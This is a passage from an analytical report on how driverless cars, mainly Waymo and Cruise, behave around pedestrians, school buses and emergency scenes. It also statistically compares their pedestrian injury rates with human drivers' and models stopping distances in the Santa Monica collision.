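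The video doesn't show what went wrong. The software may have detected the family late, or it may have predicted that they would be out of the way in time, as it did with the woman in October. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* cites reporting by The Intercept that Cruise's cars had trouble detecting children, which makes a detection failure plausible. But the group also included two adults, and the swerve suggests that the software had detected something by then.

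Waymo's record at crossings is also known mostly through complaints. In June 2026, CNN published an investigation based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos. According to the San Francisco news site SFist, it documented hundreds of alleged problems of many kinds with Waymo cars, including failures to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs.

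Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. With that many rides, this must be true of the recorded incidents. But most people who have to step back from a robotaxi presumably never report it, so we can't calculate how often it happens from the number of complaints.

A self-driving car can fail to yield even when it has read a pedestrian correctly. It may correctly predict that the pedestrian will still be two metres away when it passes, and go first. That can be illegal and frightening, but the fault is in how the developers let the car behave around people. Human drivers also fail to yield very often, as the studies of marked crossings in Munich and Olomouc found.

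### School buses, emergency scenes and hand signals

When an American school bus stops for children, it extends a stop sign and flashes red lights, and traffic has to wait. By November 2025, Austin school officials had recorded 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to KQED. Another Waymo passed one in January, after the company's recall. These cars failed to follow a simple instruction. The signal always means the same thing, and obeying it doesn't require guessing what the children intend, so software might be expected to follow it better than people do.

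Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who looked into the cases, told KQED that some were more complicated and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. He also said a software fix should stop the whole fleet from repeating an error, though the January case came after such a fix. KQED does not report any injuries from the 19 cases.

Emergency scenes are harder because the right response depends on what is happening. A driver may have to ignore a green light, cross a solid line or reverse out of a street. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

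NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", though it gave no total and named no company. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system can be unsafe even when nothing in it breaks, because its design can't cope with the situation. The agency told developers it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

San Francisco's fire department had made the same complaint three years earlier, when its chief cited 34 incidents to state regulators. The Frisc describes some cases from the department's files. A Waymo car stopped in a narrow street and forced a fire department vehicle to back up and go around the block, delaying it four minutes on its way to a medical emergency. A Cruise car drove into a crash scene where a police officer was helping a fire engine reverse. The officer jumped out of the way, and in the confusion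 the fire engine hit a parked car.

Sometimes emergency workers have to move the cars themselves. Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, counts at least six incidents in which police or firefighters drove a Waymo car away, including one during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo says it values its partnership with first responders and their feedback has helped it improve, according to Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a copy of a WIRED article.

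Hand signals are the most direct test of whether a car can understand what a person is asking for, but there is little evidence from the road about how cars respond to them. NHTSA's letter doesn't mention them. Officers often direct traffic by hand at emergency scenes, so some of these cars may well have misread a gesture, and the AI models described in the previous section were poor at choosing the right response to one. But none of these accounts has enough detail to show whether a car misread a gesture or failed to recognise the scene as a whole. The complaints about close calls with crossing guards also lack this detail.

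The Frisc also quotes Melissa Cefkin, a social researcher who used to work for Waymo, on how this looks to people outside the car. A cyclist facing a robotaxi across a junction may signal a left turn but cannot tell whether the car has recognised the signal. Even if it has, the cyclist may wait, and both lose time.

### Crowds

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. When they left, Waymo cars blocked junctions and held up traffic, and some people were stuck for over three hours, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire with a passenger inside.

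Driving over a lit firework suggests that the software failed to detect it or didn't recognise the danger. The blocked junctions are harder to classify, because a car that stops for people walking in front of it has interpreted their behaviour well enough. A human driver in the same crowd would probably edge forward and expect people to make room, and most people do. A developer could program a car to do the same, but it would then be moving towards people on the assumption that they will get out of the way, which will sometimes be wrong.

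### Why crash statistics leave most of this out

NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in October 2023, after two reports of injured pedestrians and two videos posted online, one showing the family at the crossing. The agency admitted in its *PE23018 Open Resume* that it did not know how many relevant incidents there had been. 404 Media blames this partly on the lack of an easy way for the public to report unsafe driving by self-driving cars.

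NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records in its final figures that Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had at least tried to avoid the person. A crash database would therefore leave out more than 99% of the conflicts. These conflicts can't all be counted as misreadings, because NHTSA doesn't define "conflict", and in many cases the pedestrian may have done something risky and the car may have responded well.

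One of the five may have been a true misreading. In August 2023 a pedestrian stepped off the kerb in front of a Cruise car as the traffic light changed. The car swerved, then braked, and hit the person at 1.4 mph, according to Safe Autonomy's *Safety analysis of two Cruise robotaxi* (2023). If the software had seen the pedestrian at the kerb and expected them to wait, it misread them. An ambulance took the pedestrian away, yet Cruise described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles, so injury counts can differ depending on who reports them.

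San Francisco's transport agency kept a wider list of strange behaviour by robotaxis, much of it from social media. The Frisc reports that the agency logged 877 incidents in 2023, peaking at 200 in August and falling to 10 in November, after Cruise had left the streets. The fall suggests that Cruise was responsible for most of them. An agency official thought Waymo had probably been doing a better job, but said nobody in government had the data to judge. The number of reports would also have depended on how much attention the cars were getting.

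The incidents described here are known to have caused one death, serious injuries to the San Francisco woman, an injury to the teenager's foot and a few minor injuries. According to SFist, a cyclist also alleges in a lawsuit that she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision with Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane. No investigation has traced any of these injuries to a misjudgement of what a pedestrian intended. That is weak evidence that such misjudgements don't cause injuries, because only the Tempe and Cruise investigations published enough detail to show what the software had predicted.

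Obstruction can also hurt people who never appear in a crash report. For example, a heart attack patient may die if a blocked ambulance arrives four minutes late. Arizona legislators proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed.

### What a human driver would have done

The case for human drivers is strongest at emergency scenes. The Frisc describes a 2024 incident on Nob Hill in San Francisco, where two fire engines had blocked a street and an Uber driver tried to back out of the way, but three Waymo cars were blocking the road behind the Uber. Some human drivers obstruct emergency crews too, and NHTSA notes that they can be fined or jailed for it, but a firefighter can shout at them to move. To move a robotaxi, the crew may have to reach a remote worker or get in and drive it.

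Human drivers would probably also have done better in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) reports that more than 60 Waymo cars needed moving afterwards. People can take turns at a junction when the lights are out, and a confused driver holds up one car rather than dozens. Human drivers would probably have done better, too, at the closed freeway construction zones that some Waymo cars entered. Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over this in June 2026 and suspended freeway rides while it updated the software, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

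Philip Koopman told The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then prone to overconfidence. He said Waymo had relied on remote staff instead of solving the underlying problem. Waymo replied that its recalls were proactive and that the rate of edge cases was falling as it expanded. Both could be right, because if the fleet's mileage doubles while the rate per mile falls by a third, the number of incidents still rises by a third.

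At crossings and school buses, the comparison is much less certain. An attentive driver would have stopped for the family in San Francisco. But human drivers also cut in front of families and pass stopped buses, and these incidents rarely make the news. To show that robotaxis do this more often, someone would have to count incidents involving both kinds of car at the same crossings.

A human driver probably would not have avoided two of the collisions either. A person would most likely also have hit the woman whom the Nissan threw into the next lane, though no attentive driver would then have dragged her. The child whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica in January 2026 came out from behind an SUV, so there was little or no behaviour for anyone to read.

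## Do self-driving cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do in the same places. We can't make this comparison for other companies, because they publish little or nothing about their mileage. It is too early to say whether Waymo's cars kill fewer pedestrians, and the crash data don't measure how often a car misreads someone without hitting them.

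### Seven injury crashes instead of 93

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts 7 pedestrian crashes with a reported injury over that distance. It estimates that average human drivers covering the same miles in the same areas would have had 93. The two rates are

$$\frac{7}{271.3} = 0.026 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{93}{271.3} = 0.34$$

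injury crashes per million miles. That is one every 39 million miles for Waymo and one every 2.9 million for human drivers, a difference of 93%.

Seven is a small number, so some of this could be luck. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When $\mu$ crashes are expected, the chance of exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

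The 95% interval for Waymo's expected number of crashes over this distance runs from 2.8 to 14.4. If the true average were 2.8, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing seven or more crashes, and if it were 14.4, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing seven or fewer. Compared with 93, this interval represents a reduction of between 84% and 97%. The calculation treats the 93 as exact, which it isn't, but luck alone clearly can't explain the gap.

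| Injury crashes up to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Waymo's reduction in crashes compared with human drivers is larger for pedestrians than overall, so its low total does not hide a worse record with pedestrians. It compares least well with human drivers in rear-end crashes, and a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

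The result also fits earlier ones. Waymo's first comparison of this kind, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes overall. The company's later *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into the same eleven types as the current data. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 2 pedestrian injury crashes in 7.1 million miles and 19 in 56.7 million, so there have only recently been enough miles for a precise estimate on pedestrians.

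### How Waymo calculates the 93

Waymo divides the local rate of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68 to account for crashes not reported to police. It then weights the rate by where its cars drive, which can change the rate more than that correction does. Suppose human drivers have 0.8 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs. If 20% of human driving is downtown, the county average is 0.24. But if a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with 0.59, about two and a half times as high. Waymo does this calculation with small map squares instead of two zones.

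Both sides of the comparison count only vehicles that made contact in the crash, excluding legally parked ones, and include crashes regardless of fault. For its own cars, Waymo counts any alleged injury, however minor. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it also began to include injuries of unknown severity in October 2024, which made its record look slightly worse.

### What the independent study found

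*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the full results of the IIHS study, which covers July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all ADS companies, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off or weren't really crashes, and two more that had no usable description.

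The three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for the rest.

Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 25 of the "yes" crashes and 39 of the "maybe" ones. Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is the reported 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The result depends heavily on how the crashes are coded. Counting only the "yes" crashes would put Waymo's rate 88% below that of human drivers, while counting all 372 of its driverless reports would put it 83% above.

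Including every "maybe" counted against Waymo. The police data also suggest that the researchers were not too lenient, because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes". However, the companies write the descriptions, and Jang found that the descriptions of 18 out of 241 injury crashes never mentioned the injury. Anyone relying on those descriptions could wrongly conclude that the crashes were too minor to report.

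The differences between cities are harder to interpret than they look:

| | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo's figures, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −81% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −76% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −77% | −65% |
| Austin | +3% | no Waymo injury crashes | −84% |

The Austin figure in the first column is based on only about two crashes, and the IIHS press release gives it as 4%. San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three larger samples in that column but the largest in Waymo's figures. This seems to be mainly because the human benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's own crash rate does. In Waymo's data, the benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86.

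Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is highest in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS puts the rate of police-reported injury crashes there at only 1.27. Correcting for unreported injuries would raise this to about 1.9, still less than a third of Waymo's figure. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, including quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach makes more sense for robotaxis, but it means that the size of the reduction depends a good deal on Waymo's own calculation.

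The IIHS study provides little evidence about pedestrian crashes. Of the 39 reports that involved a pedestrian, the researchers judged that only six described crashes that might have been reported to the police. Three of those six involved driverless cars, two from Cruise and one from Waymo. Human drivers hit pedestrians in 0.084 police-reported crashes per million miles, so about four would be expected over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's one crash is 76% below that number, but the 95% interval runs from 97% fewer to 69% more. The study therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less in general, but it doesn't independently confirm that they hit fewer pedestrians.

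### How wrong would the benchmark have to be?

One way to test Waymo's result is to keep its seven crashes and replace the 93 with less favourable figures.

| Human comparison | Expected crashes | Waymo's reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Without the correction for unreported injuries | 63 | 89% | 77% to 96% |
| IIHS's rate for pedestrian crashes | 23 | 69% | 37% to 88% |

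The last row probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it doesn't adjust for unreported injuries in crashes involving human drivers and assumes that Waymo's cars meet no more pedestrians per mile than a suburban driver does. Even so, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for human drivers to match the pessimistic end of Waymo's interval.

None of these comparisons adjusts for time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, Waymo's benchmark is too low and its advantage is larger than it looks. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive more at night, or they may do relatively worse then, and the data don't show which.

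An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to be hurt, which makes driverless cars look safer in overall injury figures. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. It matters much less for pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is carrying anyone. The pedestrian figures are therefore a fairer comparison in this respect than the figures for all injuries.

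It is reasonable to be suspicious of research that Waymo wrote about its own cars. The company publishes an identifier for every crash it counts, so outsiders can match the crashes to federal reports and redo the calculation. It has also published its own mistakes, including eight injury crashes that one download had wrongly labelled as having no injury. But outsiders have to rely on Waymo for the mileage, as IIHS did. An independent check on the crash reports would be valuable too, because Cruise failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a woman. Still, a company would have to hide many pedestrian injuries to produce a gap this large, and people hit by a robotaxi have good reason to complain.

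### Better drivers and newer cars

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a 93% reduction doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with sober, attentive drivers. NHTSA's shares of road deaths involving alcohol, speeding, distraction and drowsiness add up to about 69%, ignoring any overlap. Removing that share from the benchmark's 93 crashes leaves roughly 29, about four times Waymo's seven.

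This is only suggestive, because those shares cover all road deaths, probably understate distraction, and may be quite different for pedestrian injuries. But sober, attentive drivers would need a very low injury rate to match Waymo's, so it seems likely that its cars injure fewer pedestrians than those drivers do, though the margin may be smaller than it is against human drivers overall.

Professional drivers would be a natural comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers. The crash rates ranged from 14.1 to 63.9 per million miles, no doubt partly because the sources recorded minor crashes differently. Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles in that data. At the human rate in the current benchmark, about a third of one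 pedestrian injury crash would be expected over that distance, so the study had too little data to draw conclusions about pedestrians. Waymo says no public data on ride-hail crashes and mileage is yet good enough for a proper comparison.

Better evidence exists on newer cars, which often brake automatically. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

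These percentages imply that people in newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, since Waymo's rate was 8% of the average but 10% of the rate for newer cars. Lowering Waymo's pedestrian benchmark by 20%, from 93 to 74, would barely affect the result. This adjustment is rough because the claims figures don't separate pedestrians from other people. However, the claims figures have the advantage of not relying on police reports. Because they count liability claims, they also reflect who was allegedly responsible, whereas crash counts include every crash in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo.

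### Dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding found the least favourable results for automated vehicles, with 5.25 times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk and higher odds when turning. According to Jang, they compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers in California. They used a matched design to test whether an accident was more or less likely to involve an automated vehicle under particular conditions.

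Driving more at dawn or dusk could by itself produce odds nearly as high. If 5% of human driving takes place at those times but 20% of a test fleet's does, the odds for the fleet would be 4.75 times as high, even if both had the same crash rate per mile at every hour. But a fleet would need an unusual schedule to do a fifth of its driving in two such short periods, so the extra driving at those times probably doesn't explain the whole result.

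Cameras have more trouble picking out pedestrians against a low sun or in fading light, so a weakness at dusk would be a concern. Neither Waymo's benchmark nor the IIHS study can reveal one, because Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day and the IIHS study groups dawn and dusk with daylight. The study's age and its inclusion of driver-assistance systems make it poor evidence about Waymo's current cars, but whether they have a weakness at dusk remains an open question.

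The turning result is less worrying for collisions between vehicles, because Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions are 96% below the benchmark. But a car turning across a crossing also has to anticipate pedestrians, and none of these figures separate pedestrians hit by turning cars from those hit by cars going straight.

### Other operators

These results can't be extended to other companies, because IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Of the 736 reports IIHS examined, Waymo filed 488, Cruise 141, Zoox 53 and all the others 54. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving.

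Cruise's record shows why Waymo's results can't be assumed to hold for other companies. Cruise's driverless cars had two police-reportable pedestrian crashes in the IIHS sample, and had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time the company withdrew them. Human drivers would have about 0.4 such crashes over that distance at IIHS's rate, which makes Cruise look about five times as dangerous. They would have 1.7 at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, which is weighted towards busy districts, and by that measure Cruise looks about average. With only two crashes, the data are consistent with either conclusion.

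A study that seems to cover every driverless-car operator may cover only one, because companies describe driverless operation differently in the federal files. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 yields 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

### Why deaths remain undecided

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can go a long way without one and still be no safer than people. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far it would have to go. If the human rate is $r$ deaths per mile, a fleet that is exactly as dangerous as people has a probability of $e^{-rM}$ of driving $M$ miles without a death. For this to fall to 5%,

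$$M = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher US rate for 2022, about 1.34, which would lower the answer to 224 million miles.

Waymo has now driven about that far, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths at all, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. RAND's figure is also based on a national average that includes freeways and country roads. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which would mean about 6 over Waymo's 271.3 million. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving a driverless car from any company between 2021 and 2024, but Waymo drove only 50 million miles in that period,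 and human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over that distance.

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, and this is the closest available evidence. So few serious crashes make a high death rate unlikely. But if all 3 had been fatal, the uncertainty interval around that count would include the 6 fatal crashes expected from human drivers.

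There is much less evidence about pedestrians. American drivers kill about one pedestrian every 475 million miles, so they would be expected to kill 0.57 over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a 56% chance of killing nobody over that distance. City streets have more people on foot, so the right rate may be three times as high, but the chance would still be 18%. Based on the national rate, a fleet would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to pass RAND's test.

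Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, about 100 million more than six months earlier, although the newer figure also includes Atlanta. At that pace, the fleet would reach the required 1.4 billion miles in under six years, and sooner if it keeps expanding. A single death before then would not show that the cars were worse than human drivers, but it would increase the required distance.

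### How a death in Dallas counts

Late on August 7, 2026, a man was crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas outside a crosswalk when an SUV hit him. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* says the impact pushed him into the left rear of an empty Waymo car that was travelling the other way and had slowed down. He later died in hospital. Police found nobody at fault, according to a Forbes report cited by Axios.

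If a Waymo is touched at any point in a crash, Waymo classifies the crash by the worst injury anyone suffered in the whole sequence, regardless of which vehicle caused it. This therefore counts as a fatal crash involving a Waymo, even though the SUV hit the man first and the Waymo had tried to avoid him. The human benchmark follows the same rule, so a crash with a human driver in the Waymo's position would have been counted too. But it would probably be classed as a secondary crash, so it wouldn't add to the seven pedestrian crashes.

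The current figures don't include the death, because they stop at the end of June and cover only five areas, none of them Dallas. Waymo has previously left cities out of its comparison until its cars had driven enough miles there. This is a sensible way to avoid tiny samples, and it excludes those cities' miles as well as their crashes. But it also means the published record doesn't yet show how the cars perform in newer cities, where the local pedestrians and roads are least familiar.

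A crash in Los Angeles two weeks earlier shows how broad the rule is. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, which never touched the pedestrian. The crash would still count as a serious-injury crash involving a Waymo if the police report records the injury as serious. Waymo had no such crashes in its 67 million miles in Los Angeles up to June.

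As of early December 2026, no pedestrian is known to have died after a driverless Waymo was the first vehicle to hit them. (The Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an operator at the wheel.) This is reassuring but weak evidence, because few such deaths would be expected even at human drivers' rates.

### People misread but not hit

On August 28, 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father. He says a Waymo nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Waymo says the car would not have hit her. The software may have detected her fall and stopped the car as intended, or it may have predicted that she would keep walking and braked late. The event won't appear in the crash comparison whichever account is right, because the car didn't touch her.

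Nobody publishes a count of such events for Waymo, or a human rate to compare it with. Seven injury crashes in 271.3 million miles could come from software that rarely misreads people, or equally from software that misreads them every day but drives slowly enough and brakes early enough to usually avoid injuring them.

Waymo's seven crashes are also too few to show how its cars deal with unusual behaviour. Suppose that 5% of the 93 crashes expected from human drivers, or four to five, would have involved someone who waved, hesitated or directed traffic. If all seven of Waymo's crashes involved such a person, its cars would have had about 50% more crashes than human drivers in those encounters and still injured 93% fewer pedestrians overall. The federal reports could help rule this out, because they describe each crash, but the form has no field for what the software expected the pedestrian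 to do.

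## Can a car be safe around people it cannot read?

A car can avoid hitting a pedestrian without understanding them. If it goes slowly enough, passes far enough away and brakes soon enough, it can stop in time no matter what they do. It can also wait for a remote worker's advice, or show people what it is about to do, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. Waymo's injury record suggests that these precautions work well. But they take time, and the software still has to recognise the places where people are likely to do something unexpected.

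### Speed, distance and braking

Suppose a car is driving past a row of parked vans, and a child may run out from between them. She comes into view at a sideways distance $y$ from the car's path and runs at speed $u$, so she takes $y/u$ seconds to reach it. If the car is very close when she appears, its front will have gone past by then. If it is further back, it has to stop. It can always do one or the other as long as its full stopping distance is no longer than the distance it would cover in $y/u$ seconds. For a car that brakes after a delay $t$ and then slows at a rate $a$, this limits its speed to

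$$v_{\max} = 2a\left(\frac{y}{u} - t\right)$$

The table assumes that the child runs at 3 metres a second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It does not cover cases where she runs into the car's side.

| Gap between the vans and the car's path | Highest safe speed, 0.3 s delay | Highest safe speed, 0.6 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 6 mph | none |
| 2 m | 11 mph | 2 mph |
| 2.5 m | 17 mph | 7 mph |
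| 3 m | 22 mph | 13 mph |

Half a metre of extra room offsets the added risk of driving about 5 mph faster, and reacting 0.3 seconds sooner offsets that of driving about 9 mph faster. A car that reacts faster than a human driver can therefore pass places where a pedestrian could be hidden at the same speed with less risk, or go faster at the same risk. Moving over has almost no downside when the next lane is empty.

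Cars often have to pass within a metre of parked vehicles, where no useful speed guarantees that they can stop if someone steps out. Drivers have to accept a small risk on most streets and slow down where it is higher, which means judging where children are likely to appear. Software has to make the same judgement from the features of the street, but it can do so without interpreting any individual pedestrian's behaviour.

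### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, draws on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

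NHTSA opened its investigation five days later with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which says instead that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate because it cites the video. NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

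The Suburban hid the girl, but a driver could have seen that it was drop-off time outside a school, with children nearby and cars stopped in the road. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the self-driving car showed appropriate caution, including how its software is designed to behave around schools and whether it keeps to posted speed limits. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, and neither agency appears to have published its conclusions by early December 2026.

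### Would a careful driver have hit her?

Waymo says its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report points out that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video. The figure is also based on a driver doing 17 mph when the girl appeared.

By the earlier stopping formula, braking took $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$ off the square of the Waymo's speed. For the modelled driver, who starts braking later and so has less distance, the figure was $17^2 - 14^2 = 93$. With those braking distances, they could have stopped from

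$$\sqrt{253} \approx 16 \text{ mph} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{93} \approx 10 \text{ mph}$$

The 10 mph is unfair to the driver, though. Someone going more slowly also covers less ground before braking, which leaves more distance to brake in. Waymo's two impact speeds imply that the modelled driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the software does, if both brake at 7 metres per second squared. Suppose the software's delay was 0.3 seconds and the driver's 0.6. Then the girl appeared about 5.9 metres ahead, and the results at other speeds would have been:

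| Speed when she appeared | Waymo's software | Modelled attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits her at 21 mph | hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 0.7 m short | hits her at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops 2.2 m short | stops 0.6 m short |

On these assumptions, the modelled driver could have stopped in time from about 13 mph, and at 14 mph would have hit her about as hard as the Waymo did. So driving 3 mph slower would have made up for the software's faster reactions.

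The calculation assumes that the brakes work at full force as soon as they come on. It also starts every car at the same distance from the girl, although a slower car would have been somewhere else when she appeared. Finally, it treats her as standing still, but she came from the car's left and reached its right headlight. She had nearly cleared its path, so a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping, which makes the case for a lower speed slightly stronger.

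In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman says robotaxis should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that a child stepping out from a line of cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He makes the same argument about a crash six days earlier, in which a Zoox car hit the opening door of a parked car. Zoox said contact was unavoidable, but a careful driver who had seen someone park might have expected the door to open and moved over. In both cases, the situation would have given a driver useful warning before the child stepped out or the door opened.

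Koopman is right about what Waymo's model leaves out, but that doesn't mean most drivers would have done better. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones. The limit where the girl crossed was 25 mph, and in the table a driver going 25 hits her before starting to brake. A careful parent might well have been going 12, but there is no published measurement of how fast people drive past that queue, though the school's camera may have recorded it.

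The Waymo's own speed is easier to criticise. The crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. The car was not necessarily speeding, because it could have kept to 15 mph in the zone and accelerated gently to 17 after leaving it. If it had stayed at 15 mph a little longer, it would probably have stopped in time, though the margin is small and the published speeds are rounded. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 metres. A developer could program the lower speed around every school at drop-off time without improving the software's understanding of children.

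### When caution causes crashes

A car that slows or stops more than other drivers expect creates its own risks. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 crashes Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The cars had no safety driver and probably covered more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
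|---|---|
| Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| No contact with the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

Six of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. In one of them, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died. After a similar crash in Denver in August 2026, Waymo said its car was giving way to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver behind for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

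These six crashes don't show that the Waymos were wrong to give way. Human drivers who stop for pedestrians get rear-ended too, and Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is about half the human benchmark. Even if excessive caution caused all six, it would still seem worthwhile, because the benchmark in the last section implies about 34 pedestrian injury crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. But the risk from that caution falls on people other than the pedestrians it protects, including motorcyclists.

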